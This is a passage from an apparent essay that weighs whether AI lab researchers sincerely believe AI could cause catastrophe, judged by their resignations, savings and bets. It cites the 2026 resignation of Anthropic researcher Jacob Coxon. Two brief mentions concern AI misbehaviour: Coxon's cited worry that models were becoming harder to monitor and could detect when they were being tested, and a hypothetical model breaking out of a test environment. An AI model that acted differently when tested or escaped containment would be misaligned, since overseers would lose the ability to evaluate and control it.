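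In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton argues that weakness of will is different from akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgment. He imagines a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but cheerfully admits that he has never intended to. The man is akratic, but Holton doesn't think we would call him weak-willed. We would say that of someone who kept vowing to give up meat and kept succumbing to steak. For Holton, a resolution is an intention we form partly to defeat temptations we expect to feel later, and weakness of will is unreasonably abandoning a resolution because of those temptations. *What in the world is weakness of will?* later found that neither akrasia nor a broken resolution, taken alone, quite matches what people ordinarily mean by "weakness of will".

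The difference matters for researchers who set conditions for leaving. Suppose that in January Dan resolves to resign if one of his company's models ever breaks out of a test environment. He makes the resolution because he knows that he will later have more stock and more friends at the company, which could tempt him to stay. In July a model breaks out, and he decides that the breach was small and that he is needed more than before. If the stock and the friends changed his mind, he is weak-willed on Holton's account, but he isn't akratic, because he no longer thinks he ought to go. If he learned something important about the breach that he couldn't have known in January, he has reasonably changed his plans. Alison McIntyre thinks it is usually worse to talk oneself out of a judgement than to fail to act on it, so on her view Dan would at least be thinking clearly if he stayed but admitted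 that he ought to have left.

Holton also explains why someone could go on like this for years. A smoker may want to give up soon and still want each cigarette, since no single one does much harm. As long as he thinks he can smoke this one and still give up soon after, he never reaches one he has to refuse. Leaving a laboratory is similar. One more month adds very little to the danger, there is always a project to finish or a grant of shares coming up, and Dan stays by default until he picks a day to leave.

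So weakness of will is a realistic possibility. But it requires judging that leaving would be best, and many of the people whom critics accuse of it don't report thinking that. Marks and Paul Christiano, for example, have explained why they think their work might help. *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work, an appeal that made most sense if they had not yet concluded that they should leave. Some of Mills' sources come closer, since they think the companies should stop training models. But people can think their company should stop without thinking that they should resign, as Ana's support for a general halt showed.

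This doesn't show that weakness of will is rare at AI labs, because someone who thinks they ought to leave but doesn't plan to has little reason to tell their employer or a newspaper.

### How a job can change a belief

So far Dan's beliefs have explained his choice of job, or failed to. His job may also explain his beliefs.

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel uncomfortable when they notice a conflict between two things they think, or between what they think and what they do. He called this cognitive dissonance. As *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* summarises his theory, the discomfort motivates people to remove the conflict and to avoid information that would make it worse. For example, someone who hates the meat industry but eats pork chops at a family dinner may decide that the industry isn't so bad, or that their family matters more.

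Dan has a larger conflict. He could reduce it by resigning, but also by lowering his p, deciding that his work makes people safer, or telling himself that someone else would do it anyway. Psychologists have studied the last of these as "denial of responsibility". If the theory is right, people who build AI should drift towards thinking that it is safe or that they are helping. A builder who still says "10 percent" would be keeping that estimate despite pressure from his job to lower it, though the job may have raised his opinion of his own usefulness instead.

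In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith (not the philosopher who joined Anthropic) had students do an hour of boring tasks and then paid them to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. Students who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students who got $20. Festinger argued that $20 was reason enough to tell a small lie, while the students who got $1 needed another reason and so persuaded themselves that what they had said was nearly true. This is a problem for the view that huge salaries buy researchers' beliefs. On this theory, someone paid $3 million a year has less need to convince himself that the work is good, because the money is reason enough to do it.

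Later experimenters usually varied how free people felt instead of what they were paid. They had students write an essay against their own opinion, and either stressed that it was voluntary or told them to do it. The students who felt free were expected to change their minds more, because they couldn't blame anyone else for what they had written. In one well-known study from 1983, 30 students, only ten in each condition, wrote about banning alcohol on campus, and the reported effect was more than five times the typical size in social psychology.

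Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated that design with 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Participants who had a choice changed their attitudes no more than those who didn't. But people who argued against their own opinion ended up closer to the position they defended than people who wrote a neutral essay. The essays were about raising tuition fees, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, and Willem Sleegers regards the second result as some support for the core of dissonance theory. A simpler explanation is that people who have to think up arguments for a view sometimes find them convincing.

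Critics have questioned whether the two groups differed in how free they felt, and Sleegers and colleagues (2024) discuss this and other explanations for the failure. For now, it is risky to claim that freely choosing a job makes people believe in it. There is better evidence that defending a position shifts people towards it, at least for a few minutes. Many laboratory employees defend their employer's strategy to job candidates, relatives and journalists for years. It would be surprising if this had no effect on their beliefs, but nobody has shown how large the effect is.

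Dissonance is one source of motivated reasoning, in which people reach a conclusion partly because they want it to be true. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that we can't simply believe what we like, because we need a case that looks reasonable to us. This suggests that wishful thinking will affect Dan's estimate of his own influence more than it affects his p. He will meet objections from colleagues and in published papers if he says the danger is zero, but hardly anyone can challenge him if he says his presence makes the team slightly more careful.

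Motivated reasoning becomes self-deception when Dan half knows better. Gendler's example is a mother who believes that her child has committed a terrible crime but represents things to herself and others as if she believed the opposite. Elsewhere, Gendler describes self-deception as a kind of pretence that plays most of the role that belief normally plays (quoted in Doggett, *Some Questions for Tamar Szabó Gendler*). The self-deceived Dan says, like Steve, that he builds tools so that a colleague can do safety research. He has had two years to ask whether the colleague ever moved, and he changes the subject when someone offers to find out, whereas an honest Dan who was merely wrong would want to know.

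The people around a researcher may push p up instead of down. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks that Coxon is sincere and that a substantial group at the leading laboratories hold similar views. He also thinks that many of them, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch. He and his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic find that people at the laboratories work with "a religious energy", and he argues that living in such a place would distort anyone's understanding of technical progress. He also thinks that many insiders are too confident about what comes next because they bet on AI before almost anyone else and were repeatedly right. He expects people and organisations to remain a bottleneck, so he thinks these insiders overestimate how much AI will speed up its own improvement.

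Lambert puts the chance of extinction so low that he doesn't consider it worth discussing. If he is right, insiders who say "10 percent" are sincere but mistaken. But he relies on impressions shared among friends, who could have formed the same impressions if Anthropic attracted people who were already frightened. He also has a stake in the dispute, since he supports openly released models and fears that an alarmed public would restrict them. And the insiders' record has improved since he wrote. He argued in September that AI still had massive limitations in intuition and creativity, but Mills mentions that by November an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

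If both effects are real, Dan's work lowers his p and his colleagues raise it, and we don't know which effect is stronger. The best check would be to ask people for an estimate before they join a laboratory, after a year or two there, and after they leave, and compare them with similar people who turned down the same job. Suppose Dan's p was 3 percent when he joined and is 10 percent now, while friends who went elsewhere and read the same papers have moved from 3 to 6. About four of his seven points would then seem to come from where he works. The rest of us would have good reason to discount his estimate, though he would still believe it.

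## Weighing a decision to stay or to leave as evidence

Until somebody tracks researchers as they join and leave the laboratories, observers mostly have to rely on who stays and who leaves. Either choice is evidence about a researcher's credence only if people with that credence make the choice more or less often than people without it. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true by its probability if another is true.

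### What another year in the job shows

Suppose a researcher says "10 percent", and we want to know whether she really holds a credence of 10 percent or only 0.1 percent. Call people who hold 10 percent believers and people who hold 0.1 percent doubters. Suppose also that 95 percent of believers and 99 percent of doubters stay in their jobs over a year. These figures are invented, but they show how the calculation works. We multiply the odds we gave before the observation by the likelihood ratio:

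odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio.

If she stays, the ratio is 95/99, or about 0.96. If she leaves, it is 5/1, or 5. An observer who started at 50 percent would move to 49 percent after learning that she stayed, or to 83 percent after learning that she left. Staying is weak evidence because nearly everyone stays, whatever they believe.

A long career is slightly stronger evidence than a single year. If each year of staying were independent evidence, ten years would multiply the odds by 0.96 ten times, or about 0.66, and move an observer from 50 percent to 40. The actual shift should be smaller, because someone who decided in her first year that she was doing more good than harm will probably stay in her ninth for the same reason, so an observer learns less from the later years than from the first.

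The results depend on the assumptions, all of them invented:

| Assumption | Believers who stay | Doubters who stay | Staying multiplies the odds by | Leaving multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people leave | 95% | 99% | 0.96 | 5 |
| Many people change jobs for ordinary reasons | 81% | 85% | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| Half of believers leave | 50% | 99% | 0.51 | 50 |
| Nearly all believers leave | 5% | 99% | 0.05 | 95 |
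| Believers think their work lowers the risk | 97% | 93% | 1.04 | 0.43 |

Critics who say that no believer could carry on are assuming something like the fourth row. Staying cuts the odds of belief to a tenth only if no more than about one believer in ten would stay. The critics can't support that claim about believers by pointing to researchers who stayed, because whether those researchers are believers is the point in dispute.

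The second row matters in an industry where companies constantly hire from each other. The gap between believers and doubters is still four percentage points, but so many people leave for better pay or a shorter commute that a resignation on its own says very little about what a researcher believes. An observer also has to know why she left and where she went.

Suppose we want to know whether a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or 0.1 percent. Her staying would be strong evidence for the lower figure if we knew that she would start to leave at some credence between the two. Ana, who cares only about her own life, would stay at either credence. Ben, who is strictly impartial, would leave at either, so if he stays we have probably misjudged his values or his view of his own influence. Cara, who has limited concern for strangers, would leave above 3 percent if the job were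 worth $300,000 to her and nobody would replace her. If she stays on those terms, her credence probably isn't 10 percent. If the job were worth $3 million to her, her threshold would be 30 percent, so she would stay at either credence and we couldn't infer which one she held.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, had the kind of job that critics have in mind. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

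He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought staff at Anthropic had internalized them but felt compelled to race anyway. He also objected to private companies making such a decision for everyone.

He did not accuse Anthropic of misconduct. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he called it "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and did not think it was currently cutting corners on safety. He also did not think that today's AI threatens civilisation. He feared that competition would make the companies less cautious as their systems improved. He told Axios that he finally quit because of this competitive pressure, combined with models that were becoming harder to monitor and could detect when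 they were being tested.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon produced no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning, and quotes another reporter, Ian Krietzberg, who said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company. This is a reasonable complaint from anyone who wants to know what to regulate, but the lack of specifics makes the resignation better evidence of what Coxon believes. Someone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe might well resign after catching an employer lying to a regulator. But if someone thinks his employer is behaving better than its rivals and leaves anyway because of what may happen next, his departure is harder to explain unless he takes the danger seriously.

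### What the resignation cost him

Economists call an act a costly signal if it is informative because it would be too expensive for someone who didn't hold the belief. Let c be what leaving costs a researcher, and f what he expects to get from it in attention, approval and future work. Let v be the further value that a believer places on leaving, for example because he no longer takes part in something he thinks may kill people. A pretender leaves only if f is greater than c, and a believer leaves if f + v is. Leaving therefore tells the two apart when

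f < c < f + v.

Suppose leaving costs a researcher $2 million and brings attention worth $500,000. Someone who believes catastrophe is likely and values getting out at $3 million will leave, while someone who only pretends to believe it will stay. If the attention is worth $2.5 million, both will leave, so we can't infer from a resignation what the researcher believes.

Coxon's sacrifice was real, but its size is unclear. He told Axios that Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before their stock vests, and that he left after four. If he had waited two more months, he could have kept some of the stock and still resigned in protest. His refusal to wait is more informative than the resignation itself, because someone who was merely bored or wanted fame would have had good reason to wait. The average holding of $44 million per employee is a poor guide to what he lost, since it includes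 the holdings of people who joined years before him. He also gave up his future pay by leaving the industry.

Coxon kept his OpenAI stock, which reduced his loss and left him with a financial interest in AI. According to Nolan, OpenAI was reportedly aiming for a valuation of more than $1 trillion when it listed. Coxon also suggested a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, which most shareholders would not welcome. That is some evidence against the cynical view that his alarming talk about powerful AI is meant to raise the value of his shares.

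Forlini thinks Coxon showed he was "putting his money where his mouth is" by giving up the Anthropic shares, and notes that doing so protects him from the charge of profiting from the company's listing. That protection is useful to a campaigner, so someone who was only pretending to be worried might also give up shares to get it. But the relevant reward is the one Coxon expected when he decided, before he knew that his post would reach 169 million views. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, knew it would go so viral. Coxon also had no public following to exploit. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the announcement was his first tweet and he had never spoken publicly about his fears before.

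Suppose, for illustration, that in a given year 1 in 500 believers would resign publicly just before their stock vested, and 1 in 50,000 doubters would do the same. The likelihood ratio is then 100, so an observer who had put the odds that Coxon was a believer at 1 to 10 would raise them to 10 to 1. If the prospect of fame raised the doubters' rate to 1 in 5,000, the ratio would fall to 10 and the observer would end up at even odds. Either way, the resignation is much stronger evidence than a year of staying.

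Such a resignation is poor evidence for a particular credence, though. If 1 in 1,000 people with a credence of 1 percent would also resign in this way, people with a credence of 10 percent are only twice as likely to do so. Coxon wrote in the thread that AI "could" kill everyone, which a person with either credence could sincerely write.

### Doubts about his motives

Some critics thought Coxon hadn't been at Anthropic long enough to judge. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reports that the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon himself said four months, which fits what he said about vesting, and he had already spent most of three years doing similar work at OpenAI. But the short stay did make leaving less of a sacrifice, because someone who has been at a company for four months has fewer friends there,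 and less standing to lose, than someone who helped to build it.

Other critics focused on the publicity. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that discuss AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Lambert suspects that Coxon told safety advocates in advance and asked them to spread the word. In *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026), the philosopher Émile Torres also describes an apparent coordinated effort. Coxon probably did plan the announcement carefully, but a fraud would want to reach as many people as possible, and so would someone who sincerely thinks that everyone is in danger. The publicity is therefore little evidence of whether he is sincere, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

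Ben Goertzel, who has worked on human-level AI for decades, objects that Coxon already belonged to a movement that feared AI when he joined OpenAI, and chose his moment to go public with the movement's help. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he argues that Coxon was not an ordinary programmer who became frightened by his own work, though he thinks Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

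If Goertzel is right, we should be more confident that Coxon is sincere, since he held the belief before there was any audience for it. But we should give less weight to his having worked at the laboratories. If he had become frightened while working there, that would suggest he had seen something frightening inside, but he was already frightened when he arrived, so we have much less reason to think so. Goertzel's account also implies that Coxon spent three years making AI more powerful while fearing it, so anyone who inferred his opinions from his job during that time would have been wrong.

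### What he could show about his colleagues

Coxon also claimed in his thread that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. Giving up his stock is evidence that he was sincere, but sincere people can misjudge their colleagues. He would have lost the same amount if everyone else at Anthropic had thought the danger was negligible.

We should therefore weigh Coxon's claim about them as we would a witness's testimony. He had worked at both companies, so he was in a good position to know. He told WIRED that colleagues had described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity", according to Gonzales. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both stayed, confirmed much of what he said. Gizmodo notes that Coxon also acknowledged he was revealing no hidden secrets about what the industry's leaders believe, and inventing a claim is riskier when many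 people can check it.

On the other hand, worried people tend to make friends with other worried people, and may overestimate how common their worry is. Coxon's own remark that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed the stakes suggests the belief is weaker or less common there. Lambert isn't sure most people at the leading laboratories share Coxon's views.

We should also be careful about counting later resignations as separate evidence. Becker (2026), in *Second Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Quits*, reported another resignation on 12 September, apparently that of Joe Benton, who had called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" while still at the company. If Coxon's example prompted Benton to leave, the two resignations aren't independent, and an observer estimating how common the fear is shouldn't multiply the odds by 5 for each. Benton's case also shows that staying for a few days can prove little,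 since a list of colleagues who agreed with Coxon but kept their jobs would have needed correcting almost at once.

The size of Coxon's audience is not evidence. Lichtenberg cites work by Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim, true or false, comes to seem more plausible just because people keep hearing it.

Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". An employee can do the second without leaving, so Coxon wasn't treating resignation as the test of belief.

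### Other researchers who left

The earlier departures differ in what people gave up and in how closely their reasons concerned extinction.

| Researcher | Left | What they gave up | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | His job; he also expected to lose about $1.7 million in stock, but kept it | He had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly with human-level AI |
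| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | His job, though he soon joined Anthropic; any loss of stock is unknown | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | His job; any loss of stock is unknown | Several "interconnected crises", of which AI was only one |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, June 2026 | His job; any loss of stock is unknown | Concerns similar to Coxon's about AI killing everyone |
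| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | His job and all his Anthropic stock; he kept his OpenAI stock | Companies are racing to superintelligence and risking everyone's lives |

Kokotajlo sent the clearest costly signal. When he left OpenAI, the company asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose stock they had already earned. He refused, although the stock made up most of his wealth. Losing it would have been a bigger sacrifice for him than losing a larger sum would be for a rich colleague. OpenAI abandoned the threat after journalists reported it, and he kept the stock. His refusal is still equally strong evidence, because he didn't know this would happen. He told *The New York Times* that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 percent.

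Leike's departure mostly shows what he thought of OpenAI. He believed that building machines smarter than humans was dangerous, but he went to work on safety at a competitor, as we would expect of someone who had found a better place to reduce the risk.

Sharma's letter is weaker evidence about extinction. He wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and planned to become "invisible" and study poetry, according to Tech Brew (2026). At least four prominent people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that week. One of them, Zoë Hitzig, left OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. Someone who doubts that catastrophe is likely could easily have resigned for the same reason, so her resignation is not evidence that she thinks it is likely.

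Turner wrote on X that many AI researchers think their own work could wipe out humanity, and that his job had been to think about how to stop that (Williamson, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*). His account agrees with Coxon's testimony, and the two worked at different companies. Axios presumes that researchers who left Google over safety did so after their stock had vested, which would mean that leaving cost them less money than it cost Coxon.

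Leike, Sharma and Turner all worked on safety, as did Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years and called the race to human-level AI "a very risky gamble", according to Fortune (2025). If safety researchers think their work lowers the risk of catastrophe, they have more reason to stay the more likely they think catastrophe is. Their leaving would therefore count slightly *against* their thinking it likely, if we knew nothing else about them, as the last row of the first table shows. A safety researcher who leaves may have lost hope in the work or decided that he could do more outside. We can tell that he is frightened from what he says and what he gives up, but the resignation by itself adds little. Coxon's work made models more powerful, so he had a much simpler reason to leave if he was worried.

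### Who takes the jobs in the first place

Beliefs about AI affect who joins a laboratory as well as who resigns, because some people who fear AI never apply. Suppose that 500 believers in AI risk and 500 doubters are qualified to do capabilities research, and that 20 percent of the believers and 60 percent of the doubters take such a job. The laboratories then employ 100 believers and 300 doubters, so believers are half of the qualified people but only a quarter of the staff before anybody resigns. If 5 percent of the believers and 1 percent of the doubters then leave each year, about 77 believers and 285 doubters remain after five years, and believers are 21 percent of those who remain.

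In this example, most of the sorting happens when people turn the job down, which observers can't see because those people don't post resignation letters. The staff would also become calmer on average over the five years even though nobody had changed their mind, and a manager might wrongly conclude that experience of the technology reassures people.

Selection can also bring people who fear AI into the companies building it. The Algorithmic Bridge describes two groups inside these companies, people who think AI will kill us unless they are involved and people who think it will save us because they are. The first group takes the job out of fear. If Goertzel is right, Coxon was already afraid when he went into pretraining.

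We can learn something about a group from how many people leave it, but not much. With the original invented rates, a laboratory of 1,000 people would lose 20 a year if a quarter of them were believers, and 30 if half were. A single rival that paid well could easily account for that difference by hiring away ten people.

It would be better to ask safety researchers, capabilities researchers and academics the same question. The large surveys discussed earlier were not designed for this comparison, since they drew on people who had published AI papers of any kind. In a small 2021 survey, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote to about 117 people who worked on the long-term risks of AI, and 44 replied. Their median estimates of existential risk were 20 percent on one question and 30 percent on another, several times the 5 percent typical of researchers in general,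 which hints at a difference between the groups. But the questions were worded differently, and the most worried people may have been the most eager to answer. Even a perfect survey could not show whether worry leads people into safety work or results from it, unless it also questioned them before they started.

Suppose that selection has left only one believer for every three doubters in capabilities research. A critic can fairly use those odds as a starting point for judging one researcher, but shouldn't also count her job against her, because the odds already account for it. Her statements are further evidence. If 80 percent of believers but only 5 percent of doubters would tell a journalist that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, her saying so multiplies the odds that she is a believer by 16, from 1:3 to about 5:1. She is then probably sincere, even though most of her colleagues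 are doubters. If 30 percent of doubters would say it to fit in with their friends, the odds rise only to slightly below even. A critic who wants to show that she doesn't mean it would therefore do better to find out how often researchers exaggerate than to count the years she has stayed.

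## Comparing savings, bets and other private choices

Whether a researcher resigns depends on what she thinks leaving would achieve and how much she cares about strangers, but how much she saves for old age needn't depend on either. If she expects to be dead in ten years, she has little reason to save for her seventies. An observer trying to infer how likely she thinks catastrophe is would therefore have to guess at fewer unknowns with her bank statements than with only her job title.

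Ana, who cares only about her own life, would keep her job whatever she believed about the danger, so we can't tell from her career how likely she thinks catastrophe is. But we would still expect her to save less if she thought it more likely.

### How much less a believer should save

Suppose Ana earns $200,000 a year and divides it between spending now and saving for retirement. Each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her well-being, and spending in retirement, if she lives to see it, matters to her a fifth as much as spending now. Let q be the probability that AI doesn't kill her first. She should save the share x of her income that makes

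ln(1 − x) + 0.2 × q × ln(x)

as large as possible. The answer, which doesn't depend on the interest rate, is

x = 0.2q / (1 + 0.2q).

| Chance that AI kills her before she retires | Share of income saved | Saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | $33,300 |
| 10% | 15.3% | $30,500 |
| 50% | 9.1% | $18,200 |
| 90% | 2.0% | $3,900 |
| 99% | 0.2% | $400 |

A 10 percent chance of death lowers her saving by about $2,800 a year. Two colleagues with the same salary and no opinions about AI could easily differ by more than that because one pays higher rent. A 90 percent chance should make her stop saving almost entirely. Suppose she were more afraid of being poor in old age, with a risk aversion (γ) of 2 instead of 1, and started from the same $33,300. She would then save about $31,900 at 10 percent and $11,900 at 90 percent.

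The psychologist Paul Bloom tried this kind of test on a computer science professor he met at a festival. The professor had said on stage that there was a 99 percent chance that AI would make humanity extinct in ten years or so. Bloom asked him afterwards whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the professor avoided the questions. Bloom suspected that the professor's views had no effect on how he lived and that the professor didn't want to admit it.

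Bloom chose the right person to ask, because an ordinary pension would be hard to reconcile with the professor's estimate of 99 percent, though we would expect one from someone who said 10 percent. Bloom never found out whether the professor had one. Many people dislike discussing their money with someone they have just met, and Bloom conceded that it was none of his business.

### Researchers who say they have stopped saving

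Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has said publicly that he still has the workplace retirement account he opened at Google but hasn't paid into it for about ten years (Gioino 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). He thinks it more likely than not "that we don't have a decade". Somebody with Ana's preferences who put the risk at 50 percent would roughly halve their saving, so Soares either thinks the risk is well above 50 percent or also has other reasons. He stopped long before his warnings had a mass audience, so he probably didn't do it for publicity.

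Daniel Kokotajlo, who was prepared to lose most of his wealth when he left OpenAI, says he has less money each year than the year before. The remark comes from a Business Insider report by Rob Price, reprinted in Chinese in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026). Price also interviewed a safety researcher he calls Henry, who sees a roughly 50 percent chance that AI will threaten everyone's survival within a few years. Henry gives a third of his income to AI safety organisations and has given up dating to focus on his work. He also planned a shelter against engineered viruses, made from a pressurised tent, air filters and three years' food, for less than $10,000. He spoke under a false name, so he could gain little publicity from these choices.

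People can also stop saving because they are optimistic. The blogger who reprinted Price's report introduces it with a story about young AI researchers who have taken up smoking because they expect AI to cure cancer in a few years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain that if humanity will be extinct next year, nobody will be around to use the money, and if we will all be very rich next year, we might as well spend it now, while we are comparatively poor. An empty pension account therefore suggests that its owner expects AI to transform the world, but it doesn't show whether they expect the outcome to be good or bad.

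Other fears about AI are reasons to save more, because someone who thinks AI will take her job, or that the economy will collapse and leave survivors, needs a reserve. In November 2026, Annapurna (2026) posted *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on LessWrong, a forum where many people fear AI. Two readers replied, and neither had stopped. One was trying to be more careful with money, and argued that even somebody with an 80 percent chance of dying within two years needs a plan for the other 20 percent. Ana's plan for the 20 percent would be modest, at about $7,700 a year, but she isn't afraid of losing her job.

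Tax rules complicate the test further. Some people who replied to a discussion titled *No one in my org puts money in their pension* said they do put money in theirs. One pointed out that in the United States a retirement account can still make sense for someone with grave fears about AI, because they may be able to withdraw their own contributions early. Contributing to such an account may therefore reflect tax rules rather than a belief that catastrophe is unlikely.

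Mowshowitz recalls that during the Cold War, the RAND Corporation staff who planned nuclear strategy famously didn't contribute to their retirement accounts, because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. Their position was much like that of AI researchers. If the story is true, they sincerely expected a catastrophe, kept working on the weapons policy that might cause it, and were wrong about when they would die. Mowshowitz doesn't think a small but real risk of this kind should radically change how people live.

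### Tyler Cowen's challenge

In August 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen urged people worried about catastrophe to bet on a fall in the stock market by buying put options. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. If the market price drops far below the fixed price, the owner can buy shares at the lower price and sell them at the higher one. In *Mistakes in financial economics*, Cowen recommends puts that are far "out of the money", meaning that the fixed price is well below today's market price. These cost little and pay off only in a severe crash. He suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them, keeping the rest of one's savings in shares, and treating the cost as insurance if the crash never comes.

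Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a "non-trivial tail risk" that it kills everyone. Chivers thinks betting against the market would be a terrible idea if AI boosts the economy and pointless if it kills everyone. Cowen replied that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, would include earlier periods of great alarm, when the owner of a put option could collect. Few people who worry about AI buy puts, and he suspects that deep down they sense AI won't be that bad.

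In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, published in September, Yglesias (2026) finds that people who worry about AI safety mostly give optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia or getting a job at Anthropic and benefiting from its stock. Some recommend options that pay if the market soars. They believe AI will become transformative and might then cause extinction. The first belief matters most to an investor, so they make the same trades as people who expect AI to be wonderful. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing for the worriers that their view isn't easier to distinguish from optimism.

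The put's value to a researcher depends on how she expects the catastrophe to unfold. Suppose it costs $10,000 a year and pays $500,000 in a crash, which implies a market estimate of a 2 percent chance of a crash each year. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance of extinction over a decade, the risk is about 1 percent a year. If half of those catastrophes would begin with a crash, she adds half a percentage point to the market's 2 percent, and the put is worth $12,500 to her. But if, like Chivers, she also expects AI to strengthen the economy, she may estimate the chance of an ordinary crash at only 1.5 percent a year. The put is then worth exactly what it costs, and less if she would have only a few months to spend the winnings.

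Options also expire, so someone who fears a catastrophe at an unknown date has to keep buying new ones. If the crash comes in the tenth year, she will have paid $100,000 by then, and if AI companies prosper until the day they lose control, she never collects. Cowen can reply that a $500,000 payout would still leave her well ahead after ten years of payments, and he is right that an uncertain date is no reason to ignore the option altogether.

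He also fairly points out that owning Nvidia shares does little to prove that people mean what they say about AI, since they could be completely wrong and still earn a normal return. But not buying puts doesn't show that someone is unafraid. Hardly anybody buys far out-of-the-money puts, even among people with ordinary worries about a recession. We could learn something from a researcher not buying them only if she expected a slow disaster with a market crash partway through and was used to trading options.

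### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who bets on extinction can't collect after winning. Bryan Caplan, another economist, gets round this in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* by having the optimist pay in advance. He paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that nobody properly controls has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth. The bet therefore covers less than AI catastrophe as defined earlier, since Caplan would also win if humans had permanently lost control but were still alive.

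The advance payment lets Yudkowsky enjoy his winnings before any extinction, but it also turns the bet into a loan. Repaying double after 13 years amounts to paying interest of about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, and Caplan regards the arrangement mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below that. If a bank lent Yudkowsky the same $100 at 2 percent above inflation, he would owe about $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and he wouldn't have to repay either debt if everyone were dead. The bank loan would therefore be a better deal for him whether he thinks the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 99 percent.

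So Yudkowsky must have wanted something besides the money. One such motive appears, half in jest, in the terms of the bet, which required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect record in public bets to save the world.

Trust also limits the size of such a bet, because a pessimist who spends the money may be unable to repay it. Caplan can afford to risk $100 on a stranger's honesty, but risking $1 million would be rash. A pessimist who sets aside $200 to guarantee repayment gets no benefit from the $100.

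Nobody else tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colburn did in 2026. Caplan (2026) explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Colburn received $250 and will owe $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. Because the debt doubles in less than four years, the interest rate is more than 19 percent a year above inflation. Someone who would rather spend $250 now than have $500 in 2030 is either very impatient or very pessimistic. But some people would pay $250 just to make a public bet with a well-known economist, so Colburn's acceptance is weaker evidence of pessimism than the odds suggest.

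Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, though he thinks pessimists who took their view seriously obviously would. Whether they should depends on how likely they think catastrophe is. A 10 percent chance of death over ten years is about 1.05 percent a year, so somebody who would otherwise borrow at 3 percent interest should be willing to pay about 4 percent. A 90 percent chance is about 23 percent a year, which would justify borrowing from almost anyone who would lend. Caplan's remark is therefore a reasonable challenge to Bloom's professor but not to Evan Hubinger.

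People can avoid the problem of collecting winnings after a catastrophe by betting on what AI does before one. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a wager on whether American output per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. William MacAskill bet $10,000 that it will, and two others bet $25,000 each. Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet a total of $240,000 against it. At those odds, people who bet on such growth would expect to make money if they think it more than 20 percent likely. But an extra dollar would mean less to them in a boom that large, so they may need to be somewhat more confident for the bet to be worth taking.

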